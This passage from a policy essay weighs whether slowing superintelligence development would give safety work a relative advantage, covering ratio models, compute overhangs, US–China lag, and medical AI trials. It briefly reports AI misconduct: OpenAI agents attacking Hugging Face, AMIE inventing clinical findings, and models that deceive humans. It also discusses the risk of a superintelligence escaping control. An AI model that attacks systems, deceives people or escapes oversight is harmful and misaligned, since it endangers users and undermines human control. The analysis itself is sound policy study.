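| Case | *a* | *b* | Years until superintelligence | Safety on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
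| No ban | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Safety slows less than capabilities | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Both slow equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Safety slows more than capabilities | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12 | 4.8 |

In the last case, the world waits twice as long and ends up less prepared. Nobody knows how far away superintelligence is, but we don't need to know *K* to tell whether a ban passes the test. *K* only affects the size of the gain. With *b* at 0.8 and *a* at 0.5, a ban adds 3.6 units of safety if six units of capability work remain, and only 0.6 if one remains.

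The value of *a* has to describe the frontier worldwide. Suppose the ban halves American progress, but foreign laboratories keep the frontier moving at 90% of its old speed, while the world's safety work, much of it American, falls to 80% of its old rate. Superintelligence then arrives after 6.7 years with 5.3 units of safety, less than without the ban. Tomasik similarly worried that if the people chasing fast breakthroughs carried on while everyone else slowed down to think, the careful people would be less likely to win the race. He thought this mattered little for competition between the United States and China, because most civilian technology crosses borders and China might catch up with American levels of humane concern within a few decades, which is not very reassuring if superintelligence is only years away.

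Drug laws are an example of a ban that held back the wrong people. Sandberg says that decades of prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on recreational drugs, while criminals kept inventing new drugs and ways to make them. He concludes that bans affect research and business more than the technology itself, partly because researchers want respectability, as Benson-Tilsen also expected. For AI, this implies only that *a* would fall. Safety researchers also want respectability, and many of them work for the same companies.

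Governments could also raise the ratio by leaving capabilities alone and increasing safety progress by 60%. The world would then have 9.6 units of safety after six years, which matches the successful ban in the table and doesn't delay any medicines. Sandberg prefers this approach where it can work, partly because it needs less agreement. A single willing funder can pay for a protective technology, whereas preventing the release of a dangerous one requires every developer to hold back.

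Solar power is an encouraging precedent. People who wanted a substitute for fossil fuels supported it for decades, and the price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. However, manufacturers improve by making the same product many times, and alignment researchers may not improve so predictably.

Companies may also have too little reason to pay for the work themselves. Nielsen points out that markets are good at safety when a danger hits customers immediately and visibly. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet, never really recovered after three of them crashed in its first year, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow or hard to measure, or when it falls on other people. A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger everyone, including people who never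 bought anything from its maker.

### What the ratio leaves out

The formula treats all protection as work that a ban could slow. But some protection, such as lawmaking and public adaptation, depends mostly on how much time passes. Tomasik imagines people in the Middle Ages advancing rapidly to the verge of general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but he doubts that this could have made up for the centuries of experience they had skipped.

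Suppose lawmaking and public adaptation add half a unit of protection every year, whatever happens in the laboratories. Without a ban, there are 9 units after six years, 6 from safety work and 3 from lawmaking and adaptation. If a ban halves the speed of both capability work and safety work, there are 12 units after twelve years, 6 from each source. A delay can therefore help even when *a* and *b* are equal. It can also help when safety work slows more than capability work, since the last case in the table would now give 10.8 units, still more than the 9 without a ban.

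This is a good reason to value delay, but the sum assumes that a better law can make up for less alignment research. Even a law that stops a company from building a system nobody knows how to control can't make that system controllable. Delay can also make agreement on AI harder, for example if a new Cold War develops between the United States and China, a possibility Tomasik mentions.

The formula also assumes that capabilities grow at a steady rate until superintelligence arrives. A slowdown might instead create an overhang, in which chips and ideas pile up and then allow a sudden jump. Suppose a ban with *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.8 lasts six years and then lapses. Developers have done three of the six units of capability work needed for superintelligence, and they do the other three in a single year with the chips they have saved up. If safety progress returns to its old rate that year,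 the world has 5.8 units of safety after seven years, slightly less than it would have had without the ban.

Tomasik and Bostrom both distrust the related argument that people should advance a technology now so that society takes its risks seriously before an overhang builds up. Tomasik says this kind of reasoning can justify any speed of development. But the numerical example implies only that supporters of a ban should plan for what happens when it ends, not that anyone should hurry.

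Developers may also respond to better safety by taking more risks. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a simple game in which a laboratory chooses how capable a system to build and how much safety work to do. Outsiders then add more safety work. In the game, this always improves the chance of survival, because the laboratory has already made its choice. In reality, a laboratory that expects outside help might build something more capable. The 9.6 units in the table would then protect against a more dangerous system than the 6 units did.

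Even a large gain in safety may be too small to prevent a catastrophe. If a safe superintelligence requires 8 units of safety, going from 6 to 9.6 is enough, but if it requires 20, the ban has only postponed the catastrophe.

### Technologies that are hard to sort

Applying the test requires deciding which work counts as safety, which Nielsen thinks is much harder than it looks. Many analysts feared that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which seems purely defensive, would make a country more likely to strike first by protecting it from retaliation. A country could turn a vaccine into a weapon by keeping it from its enemies. Some people tell Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective because they could help humans keep up with AI, while others find them obviously dangerous because companies or governments could use them to control people.

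A safety measure may also move a danger somewhere else. *Thinking Out Loud*, a post on the Summer of Protocols forum, gives the example of SUVs, which protect their own passengers but shift some of the risk to people in smaller cars.

AI has many such cases. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. Alignment research makes a model more obedient, which also makes it a better product, and Nielsen and many others have argued that some safety work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. Such work adds to both *s* and *c*, so counting safety researchers before and after a ban would not be enough to measure *b*.

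Sandberg replies that people often disagree about whether a technology is good, but less about what would make it safer. He thinks technological fixes work best when they act directly on the problem, people can judge the results by fairly uncontroversial standards, and engineers can improve something that already exists. Better screening of online orders for synthetic DNA fits this description well. It catches dangerous orders before anyone fills them, and a company could check its screening by placing test orders.

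Sandberg also concedes that the principle is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and usually mixed. Near-frontier AI is clearly one. He still thinks the approach is very clear for alignment, because disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe. Both points are reasonable, but the second supports more work on alignment without showing how much general AI to hold back. Nielsen advises continually reassessing what counts as protective, using independent evaluators with different backgrounds. That would suit a funding programme, which can change its grants every year, better than a permanent ban.

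### Forecasts of danger

People have a poor record of predicting what inventions will do. Sandberg recalls that when the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. The authorities told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber. Legislators may not be much better at predicting the uses of AI.

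Forecasting isn't hopeless despite these failures, and Sandberg thinks it is easier in three situations. The first is when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature. Physicists, for example, could tell long before the first atomic bomb that nuclear reactions would release far more energy than chemical ones. The second is when the technology improves gradually, so people can learn from weaker versions. The third is when it spreads slowly enough for people to see the harm and respond, as they did with cars.

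Superintelligence fits the first description fairly well, since people worry about it mainly because it would be far more capable than those who would have to control it. Whether it fits the second depends on whether AI progress stays as gradual as Anthropic describes. It doesn't fit the third, because a company can release a new model to the whole world in a day.

Nielsen is tempted to give up on long-range foresight and deal with problems only when they are imminent or well understood. That works for aircraft, because manufacturers can learn from a crash, but it would be dangerous for something that might kill everyone the first time it went wrong. A safer response to poor forecasts is to choose protections that are useful even if the forecast is wrong. Better vaccines and better detection of new diseases would save lives even if nobody ever used AI to design a virus. A general slowdown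 of AI has no such benefit, so if the danger turns out to be much smaller than the slowdown's supporters believe, it will mostly just have delayed AI.

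## Whether safety and defensive work would slow as well

Much of the world's safety research happens inside the companies that a superintelligence ban would affect most, and it uses the same chips and often the same models as their capabilities research. A ban could easily slow both kinds of research and so fail the ratio test.

Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) discusses this problem at length. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks people need three abilities to develop advanced AI safely: making each new level of capability safe, judging how dangerous the next level would be, and holding development back when safety requires it. He calls the third "capability restraint" and values it mainly because safety research takes time. He says that if people can't make the next generation of AI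 safe in the time they have, everyone may die, and that opponents of restraint who accept that this could really happen have no plan for surviving it.

Carlsmith thinks the extra time should be used mainly for alignment research on actual AI systems, so a slowdown that also stopped this research would defeat its purpose. He accepts that restraint could fail or backfire in several ways, some of which would hold back protective work along with capabilities.

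### Safety research without new models

In 2023, when campaigners wanted a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would damage alignment research. Researchers make a system safer by watching it misbehave, choosing a correction and trying again. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She also expected governments to check whether safety projects might make AI more capable, which would slow the projects much as drug regulators slow medical research.

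Belrose's main evidence was historical. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They did theoretical work, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. By her account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has admitted that its efforts in those years failed, and most people now see Stuart Russell's main research programme from that period as irrelevant to modern AI. The methods that worked came with large language models. They included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

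The comparison with 2015 is weaker than it looks, because researchers then had no capable models, while researchers in a pause that began today would have many. The field was also tiny then, which may explain some of its poor results. Belrose also found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, but later models have made that look complacent. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face in a way that no model from 2023 could have.

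That incident does support the more general point, which Belrose and Amodei both make, that researchers learn more from stronger models. Nobody could have studied how a large swarm of agents goes wrong before such swarms existed. METR's assessment of Anthropic likewise depended on data about the company's latest models.

All existing models would remain available for study during a freeze, and a lot of useful work doesn't need the newest one. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October 2026 GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Defenders could learn from this experiment that they need to ship fixes faster, and they could repeat it during a freeze.

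Alignment research would probably see diminishing returns in a long freeze. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that progress slows as researchers solve the easier problems first, but speeds up as more people join the field and as the models they study become more like the ones that will eventually be dangerous. He guesses that these effects would roughly cancel out and give steady progress. In a freeze, the models would stop changing, so progress should gradually slow unless many more people join.

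Safety researchers also use AI models as workers. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow to solve a hard version of the problem quickly, so he puts much of his hope in AI systems that do alignment research. A freeze would limit how capable these systems could become, but it could free chips reserved for training the next model to run more copies of the current one. Government rules would have to allow this, and Carlsmith says a slowdown that relies on automated research must leave researchers enough computing power and access to sufficiently capable models.

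The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might also slow safety research, because its ban on possession covers models that deceive humans. Researchers who study deception need such models, and they might have to give them up unless the law exempted their work.

### Overhangs

Belrose most feared an overhang, the stock of better chips and algorithms that developers can't use to train stronger models until a pause ends. She thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps in capability. When progress is gradual, people can use well-tested AI systems to help align slightly stronger ones, but after a big jump, the new system may be far more capable than anything they could use to check it.

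Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. Even existing models would perform better, since cheaper computing lets a model generate many answers to a question and compare them.

Better algorithms could add much more than better hardware. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, algorithms would become 8 times as efficient over a two-year pause, while hardware would become about 1.7 times as good. Developers could then get about 14 times as much effective computing power for the same money, not counting any extra chips they had bought.

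A large overhang requires several things to be true:

- Chipmakers keep investing although their biggest customers can't train larger models. This is plausible, because the same chips also run existing models and have many uses outside AI.
- Researchers keep finding better algorithms without large experiments. This is more doubtful. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow in a pause that reduces both the number of people working on capabilities and the computing power they have for experiments. As Davidson's example showed, some improvements only pay off in very large training runs, which a pause would forbid.
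- The limits end suddenly.

If algorithms improved at half their usual rate, the 14-fold gain would shrink to about fivefold. A slowdown that still let developers train somewhat stronger models would leave less of an overhang than a complete pause, because developers would use some of the new chips and ideas as they arrived.

In most cases, an overhang would only let developers catch up to where AI would have been without a pause. The danger is that they would make years of progress in months, with less time to notice problems.

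McAleese worries about a different effect of cheap hardware. If a pause lasts until many organisations can afford to build a superintelligence, there will be more competitors, and some will be too small to have a safety team. They would also be harder to inspect than a few big companies. In the worst case, anyone could build one on a personal computer. He considers encouraging the leading companies to buy more hardware so that they build superintelligence first, but admits that this could speed up AI and leave less time for alignment. Slowing hardware progress would avoid that problem.

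Most of the danger from a sudden jump goes away if limits continue after the pause. Carlsmith would have regulators set a safety standard for each new level of capability and let developers proceed when they meet it. He thinks it misleading to imagine one pause in which researchers make a lot of progress, followed by a return to the old race. If the rules capped the combined gain from hardware and algorithms at fourfold a year, the 14-fold backlog would take nearly two years to use up, even if nobody added to it. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily see what a company knows about algorithms. Kaplan prefers limits based on what finished models can do, which would cover both hardware and algorithms.

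Belrose doubted that governments would manage anything so careful. She expected the decision about when to end a pause to become part of the culture war, with little connection to the state of safety research. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also thinks that stopping AI progress and resuming it later from a worse position would be a blunder. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which he compares to flattening a curve, but says nobody has settled how it would work.

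A slowdown caused by an unclear law would have no schedule. If a high court interpreted the law narrowly, developers who had been holding back could all go ahead the next day.

### A halt in one country

How much an American halt would delay the world's most advanced AI depends on how far behind the best foreign developers are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates this gap for open-weight models. The best of them on 3 December 2026 was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that combines several tests. The first publicly available closed model to score at least that much was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

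If every American laboratory had stopped work that day while the best Chinese laboratory, three months behind, kept improving at its usual pace, the world frontier would have stood still for three months until the Chinese laboratory caught up. It would then have advanced as fast as before, but three months later than without the halt. Extending the halt from one year to ten would not have lengthened the delay.

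The ratio test is whether capabilities slow by a larger proportion than safety work. Suppose the lag is three months and the halt reduces the world's safety work by 20% for as long as it lasts. In a one-year halt, the frontier would do nine months' worth of work, or 75% of the usual amount, so capabilities would slow more than safety work. In a three-year halt, the frontier would do 92% of the usual amount, so safety work would slow more. Both would slow by the same proportion in a 15-month halt.

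| Estimated lag | World progress in a one-year halt | World progress in a three-year halt | Halt fails the test after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka) | 75% | 92% | 15 months |
| 4 months (Epoch AI) | 67% | 89% | 20 months |
| 12 months (upper end of Amodei's estimate for hacking) | 0% | 67% | 60 months |

Epoch AI's figure is the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026, measured on its own index. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* puts the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from the previously debated six to nine. Amodei's estimate, reported in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), is from May and covers only the most dangerous hacking abilities, in which he thought China was 6 to 12 months behind. Dangerous abilities matter more here than average test scores, so his longer estimate may be more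 relevant, if it still holds.

These measures also leave out models that companies have not released. If American laboratories have private models several months ahead of their public ones, a halt that applied inside the companies would delay the frontier by more than three months. Chinese laboratories may have private models too. They might slow down without American results to learn from, since it is easier to follow a method that someone else has shown to work. But Belrose expected other governments to encourage AI investment while their rivals were pausing, and the least cautious researchers to leave for laboratories in those countries. The estimated lag of two or three months could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the error would have to be much larger for a long American halt to be an effective way to slow AI progress worldwide.

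Supporters of a slowdown mostly accept this and want an international agreement. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States should resume, going as slowly as it could without losing. Because the American pause in this plan is a bargaining move, three months could be long enough.

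Carlsmith gives an example of why negotiation might work. In it, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and eventually 10% if both hold back. If the rival races, you do better to race too, because you lower the risk and get more say in the world that survives. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which few governments would accept for the sake of more power. So once both sides are racing, or both are holding back, neither gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

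The numbers are invented, and Carlsmith warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race whatever the others do. Even a good agreement might not last long, because some computing power would escape it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, so the developer with a tenth could take anywhere from about one and a half to four years. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could prevent anyone from building catastrophically dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips and tightening the limits as algorithms improved.

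### Pandemics, wars and other dangers

If Bostrom was right in 2002 that a superintelligence could help with other threats, delaying one also delays that help. McAleese compares those threats with the risk from superintelligence itself, using a distinction that EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits to Bostrom. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. A step risk comes from a single change, such as building the first superintelligence, and waiting does not by itself increase it.

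McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. He took most of his other numbers from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated that nuclear war and climate change each carry about a 1 in 1,000 risk of existential catastrophe per century. All the state risks combined come to about 0.003% a year. By these estimates, a year's delay would remove roughly 300 times as much risk as it added.

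The comparison is much closer for other new technologies. Ord put the risk this century at about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and about 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers. McAleese adds 1 in 50 for other technologies and gets a total of about 8%, not far below Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, this would be less than 0.1% a year, but these are also step risks and could be concentrated in short periods.

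Suppose cheap engineered viruses arrive during a five-year delay, when the world has no superintelligence to help against them. If superintelligence would have removed that risk entirely, the delay adds about 3.3 percentage points of risk. At McAleese's rate, five years of alignment research reduce risk by 5 points, so the delay still lowers total risk. If the slowdown also halves the speed of alignment research, the reduction is only 2.5 points and the delay raises total risk.

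His estimate of one point a year is, as he says, a guess. Carlsmith works out how small the yearly reduction in AI risk could be and still justify a delay. He assumes a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence would eliminate that risk, a delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 points a year. Someone who also counts the ordinary deaths that superintelligence might prevent would need a reduction closer to one point a year. Carlsmith thinks alignment research could easily lower the risk this fast for several years, though maybe not for decades. For the same reason, he criticises campaigners who would continue a pause until somebody could practically prove that AI was safe.

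AI short of superintelligence can reduce or increase other dangers. Tools for developing vaccines or detecting new diseases would make waiting for superintelligence less harmful, so a slowdown that spared them would be easier to justify. But general models may also help more people make biological weapons, and Carlsmith says defences may not improve fast enough to compensate. He sees this as a reason that any pause should come earlier. Attackers would keep any open-weight models they had already downloaded, so a freeze could favour them unless defenders were allowed to keep improving their own tools.

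### Concentrated power and political backlash

Some protective work consists of building institutions, and enforcing a slowdown could damage them. Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it would concentrate power. He is fairly relaxed about domestic regulators. The American aviation regulator, for example, can decide whether an aircraft is safe without building any, and competing manufacturers can show it their designs without showing each other. Hostile countries have no such neutral body. If the United States had to show its methods to international inspectors, it would assume that China would soon have them too. Governments might then prefer a single shared AI project, or one country might use AI-powered military superiority to impose limits on everyone else. The surveillance needed to stop secret algorithm research frightens him even more than the measures needed to control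 chips.

Carlsmith also warns that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian governments, which could use AI to hold power permanently. A clumsy law might make no one safer, provoke a political backlash, and make later safety laws harder to pass. Or the campaign for a ban might fail, wasting effort that could have gone into alignment research.

But he says unrestrained development can also concentrate power, in a company or government that gets far ahead. A slowdown would leave more time to prepare for biological attacks and social disruption, and to design checks and balances for a world with advanced AI. He supports serious work on restraint, but disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up technical work and focus on a ban. He thinks alignment research could be decisive whether or not governments slow AI down.

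### Slowdowns that spare protective work

Safety and defensive work is most likely to slow less than capabilities when the rules restrict capabilities research directly. For example, Amodei wants the law to require a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, lasting perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Only capabilities research would have to wait, so safety researchers could study and use a new model immediately.

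The delay would be fairly short. Lifland generously assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. His model predicts that AI able to do AI research as well as the best humans would arrive about two months later than otherwise, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's 14-day version, if it continued throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would cause a delay of only two or three days. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

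Broader limits on new models could give more time and still favour safety and defensive work, especially if companies moved resources into safety. Suppose a company uses 90% of its research computing for capabilities and 10% for safety. A rule that halved the capabilities share would free 45% of the total, and moving a quarter of that to safety would more than double the computing used for safety. But the company might use the freed computing to serve more customers, so the rule would need to direct some of it to safety.

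A complete freeze on stronger models could also pass the test for a few years if the main AI powers joined, researchers kept access to existing models, and limits continued afterwards. If the other powers stayed out, it would probably pass only until foreign laboratories caught up. A ban on possessing dangerous models, with no exemption for research, could fail even if every country took part, because it would stop much of the work that the delay was meant to allow. Fear of an unclear law could slow safety work too, since researchers who deliberately test models for deception or hacking have at least as much reason to be afraid as anyone else.

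## Medical and scientific benefits, and the kind of AI that produces them

The case for welcoming a slowdown also depends on how much good the delayed AI would have done. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wrote in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) that prohibiting advanced AI would "halt scientific progress", and that today's systems are already driving breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, he said in a statement for ITIF (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for American families. He called the benefits of AI "already tangible" and many of the worst risks speculative.

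The strongest form of the argument is that AI already helps doctors and scientists, and each generation of general models has been useful for more kinds of work than the one before. Later generations might solve problems that have defeated people for decades. Because general models are useful in so many fields, nobody can list in advance the cures a ban would prevent. In response to fears of AI-designed viruses, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests that the same AI might help design a universal vaccine against natural and artificial viruses. A ban on that AI would rule out the vaccine along with the AI-designed viruses.

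Castro's contrast between tangible benefits and speculative risks is less convincing. The tangible benefits come from existing AI, most of which a ban on superintelligence could leave in use (although the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would probably outlaw the strongest current models). A slowdown threatens the benefits of later models, which are forecasts, as the risks are. How well past results support that forecast depends on what kind of AI produced them. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, which quotes Castro, cites the analysis of medical scans as something current AI does well. Narrow AI can do that job, so its success is weak evidence of what the world would lose by holding back general models.

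### Reading scans

Some of the best evidence for AI in medicine comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers there randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. In the AI group, software first estimated how likely each mammogram was to show cancer. Two radiologists then read the high-risk mammograms and one read the rest, with the software helping them spot suspicious areas.

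*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that the radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. If screening finds more cancers, fewer should turn up later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by counting the cancers that screening had missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening with AI therefore caught 80.5% of cancers (6.4 of every 7.95), while standard screening caught 73.8%. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

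The 12% fall in missed cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial's main aim was to show that AI was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it did. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. Even so, finding at least as many cancers with little more than half the reading is valuable to a health service.

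The software, Transpara, is narrow AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as a convolutional neural network, a long-established design for recognising patterns in images. Transpara can't summarise a paper on cancer or write a computer program, and it doesn't bring anyone closer to superintelligence.

Other narrow systems have done well at similar tasks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a system examining 115,973 screening cases detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. The system would also have called back more women for further tests (6.5% compared with 5.5%). Sánchez describes a 685-patient trial of software that analyzes video during a colonoscopy to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one in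 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not, and most of the additional growths were small.

Narrow tools can also perform poorly. When independent researchers tested a model that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Relying on a good tool may also weaken doctors' own skills. In one study, doctors who had become used to AI found growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain some of the drop.

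### Language models in the clinic

Most of a doctor's work is less well defined than reading a scan. Patients describe several symptoms at once, and the doctor has to decide which questions to ask, what the illness probably is and how to treat it. General language models are better suited to this than models built only to read scans, because they can read free text on any illness.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports what is probably the strongest trial of such a model, run in 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, run most consultations there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. As an officer typed notes on a patient, GPT-4o checked them and showed a green, yellow or red signal,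 with suggestions.

The officers treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having received a wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. These raw rates are a little misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic saw 329 patients with AI and only 24 without. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the team estimated that AI prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, and the benefit may be small or nonexistent.

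The tool did improve the officers' notes. Reviewers who compared 2,000 consultations were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. Patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, and running the model cost about 4 cents per patient.

Several things may explain why better notes did not lead to clearly healthier patients. Few treatments failed in either group, so there was little to improve. The clinics already audited their staff and gave them regular feedback. Officers also often ignored good advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified. A more capable model would not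 automatically solve that problem, since doctors can ignore its advice too.

An earlier study in the same network of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), had looked more encouraging. It compared 39,849 visits with and without an almost identical tool, and OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) announced that clinicians using the tool made fewer errors. Staff of OpenAI and the clinics wrote most of the study. Its result is compatible with the later trial, which also found better work in the records, but it is a reason to be careful with claims that AI improves health when the evidence is about errors in records.

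In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Specialists who didn't know which assessments had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with it and 24.3% of those made without it. They preferred the assessment made with AMIE in 47% of cases and the one made without it in 33%.

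That is a large difference, though the study was small and used past records, so no patient's treatment depended on it. AMIE sometimes invented findings. The cardiologists reported a probably clinically significant error of this kind in 6.5% of cases, though they could often get AMIE to correct itself by questioning it. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76% on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If that result is right, the doctors gained almost nothing from access to a system that diagnosed the cases better than they did.

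None of these trials tested a frontier model of late 2026. By the time the Kenyan trial ended, o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on OpenAI's own health benchmark. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's smaller, faster models. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better, and they may well be right, but trials take so long that the models they test are usually out of date when the results appear.

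The most promising medical use of general models may be to supply expertise where experts are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in rich countries. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, can kill young adults without warning. O'Sullivan and colleagues note that about 60% of Americans who have it don't know they do, and that 27 states have no specialist centre for it. A model as good as AMIE could help many of these patients if doctors used it well. But AMIE already exists, so if a slowdown left it legal, patients would lose only the extra benefit of a better model.

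### Drugs designed with AI

By "breakthroughs," Castro probably means new treatments more than better notes, and software has already helped design some promising drugs. Zasocitinib appears to be the furthest along. It is a daily pill for psoriasis, which causes itchy, scaly patches of skin. Nimbus Therapeutics, a small American company, designed it with software from another company, Schrödinger. After a successful mid-sized trial, the Japanese drug maker Takeda agreed in December 2022 to buy the drug for $4 billion in guaranteed cash, according to BioPharma Dive.

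Takeda (2026) then tested zasocitinib in two phase 3 trials, the large studies regulators normally want before approving a drug. The trials enrolled 693 and 1,108 people in 21 countries. After 16 weeks, about 70% of people taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with about 30% of those taking an older pill and about 12% of those taking a placebo. In another trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for Sotyktu, a newer rival drug (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). The US drug regulator, the FDA, is due to decide on approval in mid-March 2027.

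AI's share of the credit for this success is debatable. Zasocitinib blocks an enzyme called TYK2, and its designers relied heavily on physics-based software that calculates how tightly each possible molecule would bind to the enzyme. In an interview with Dermatology Times, Graham Heap of Takeda credited AI with greatly increasing the number of compounds that researchers could design and screen. Whether or not the software counts as AI, it was built for chemistry, and no frontier language model designed the drug.

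Rentosertib is a better example of a drug that came from AI, but it is earlier in development. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI to pick the drug's target protein and to help design the molecule. In a 12-week trial, patients on the best-known dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20.3, according to MedPath. This early result could easily shrink in a longer trial. Insilico started a phase 3 trial in July 2026. Insilico's software, like Schrödinger's, specialises in drug discovery.

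General models are now part of this work too. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) lists coding agents and scientific assistants among the tools Nimbus uses, alongside its older chemistry software. A slowdown would affect tools like these. But a drug that exists only because of a 2026 coding agent would probably need years of testing before anyone could say how good it was.

### The steps that AI does and does not shorten

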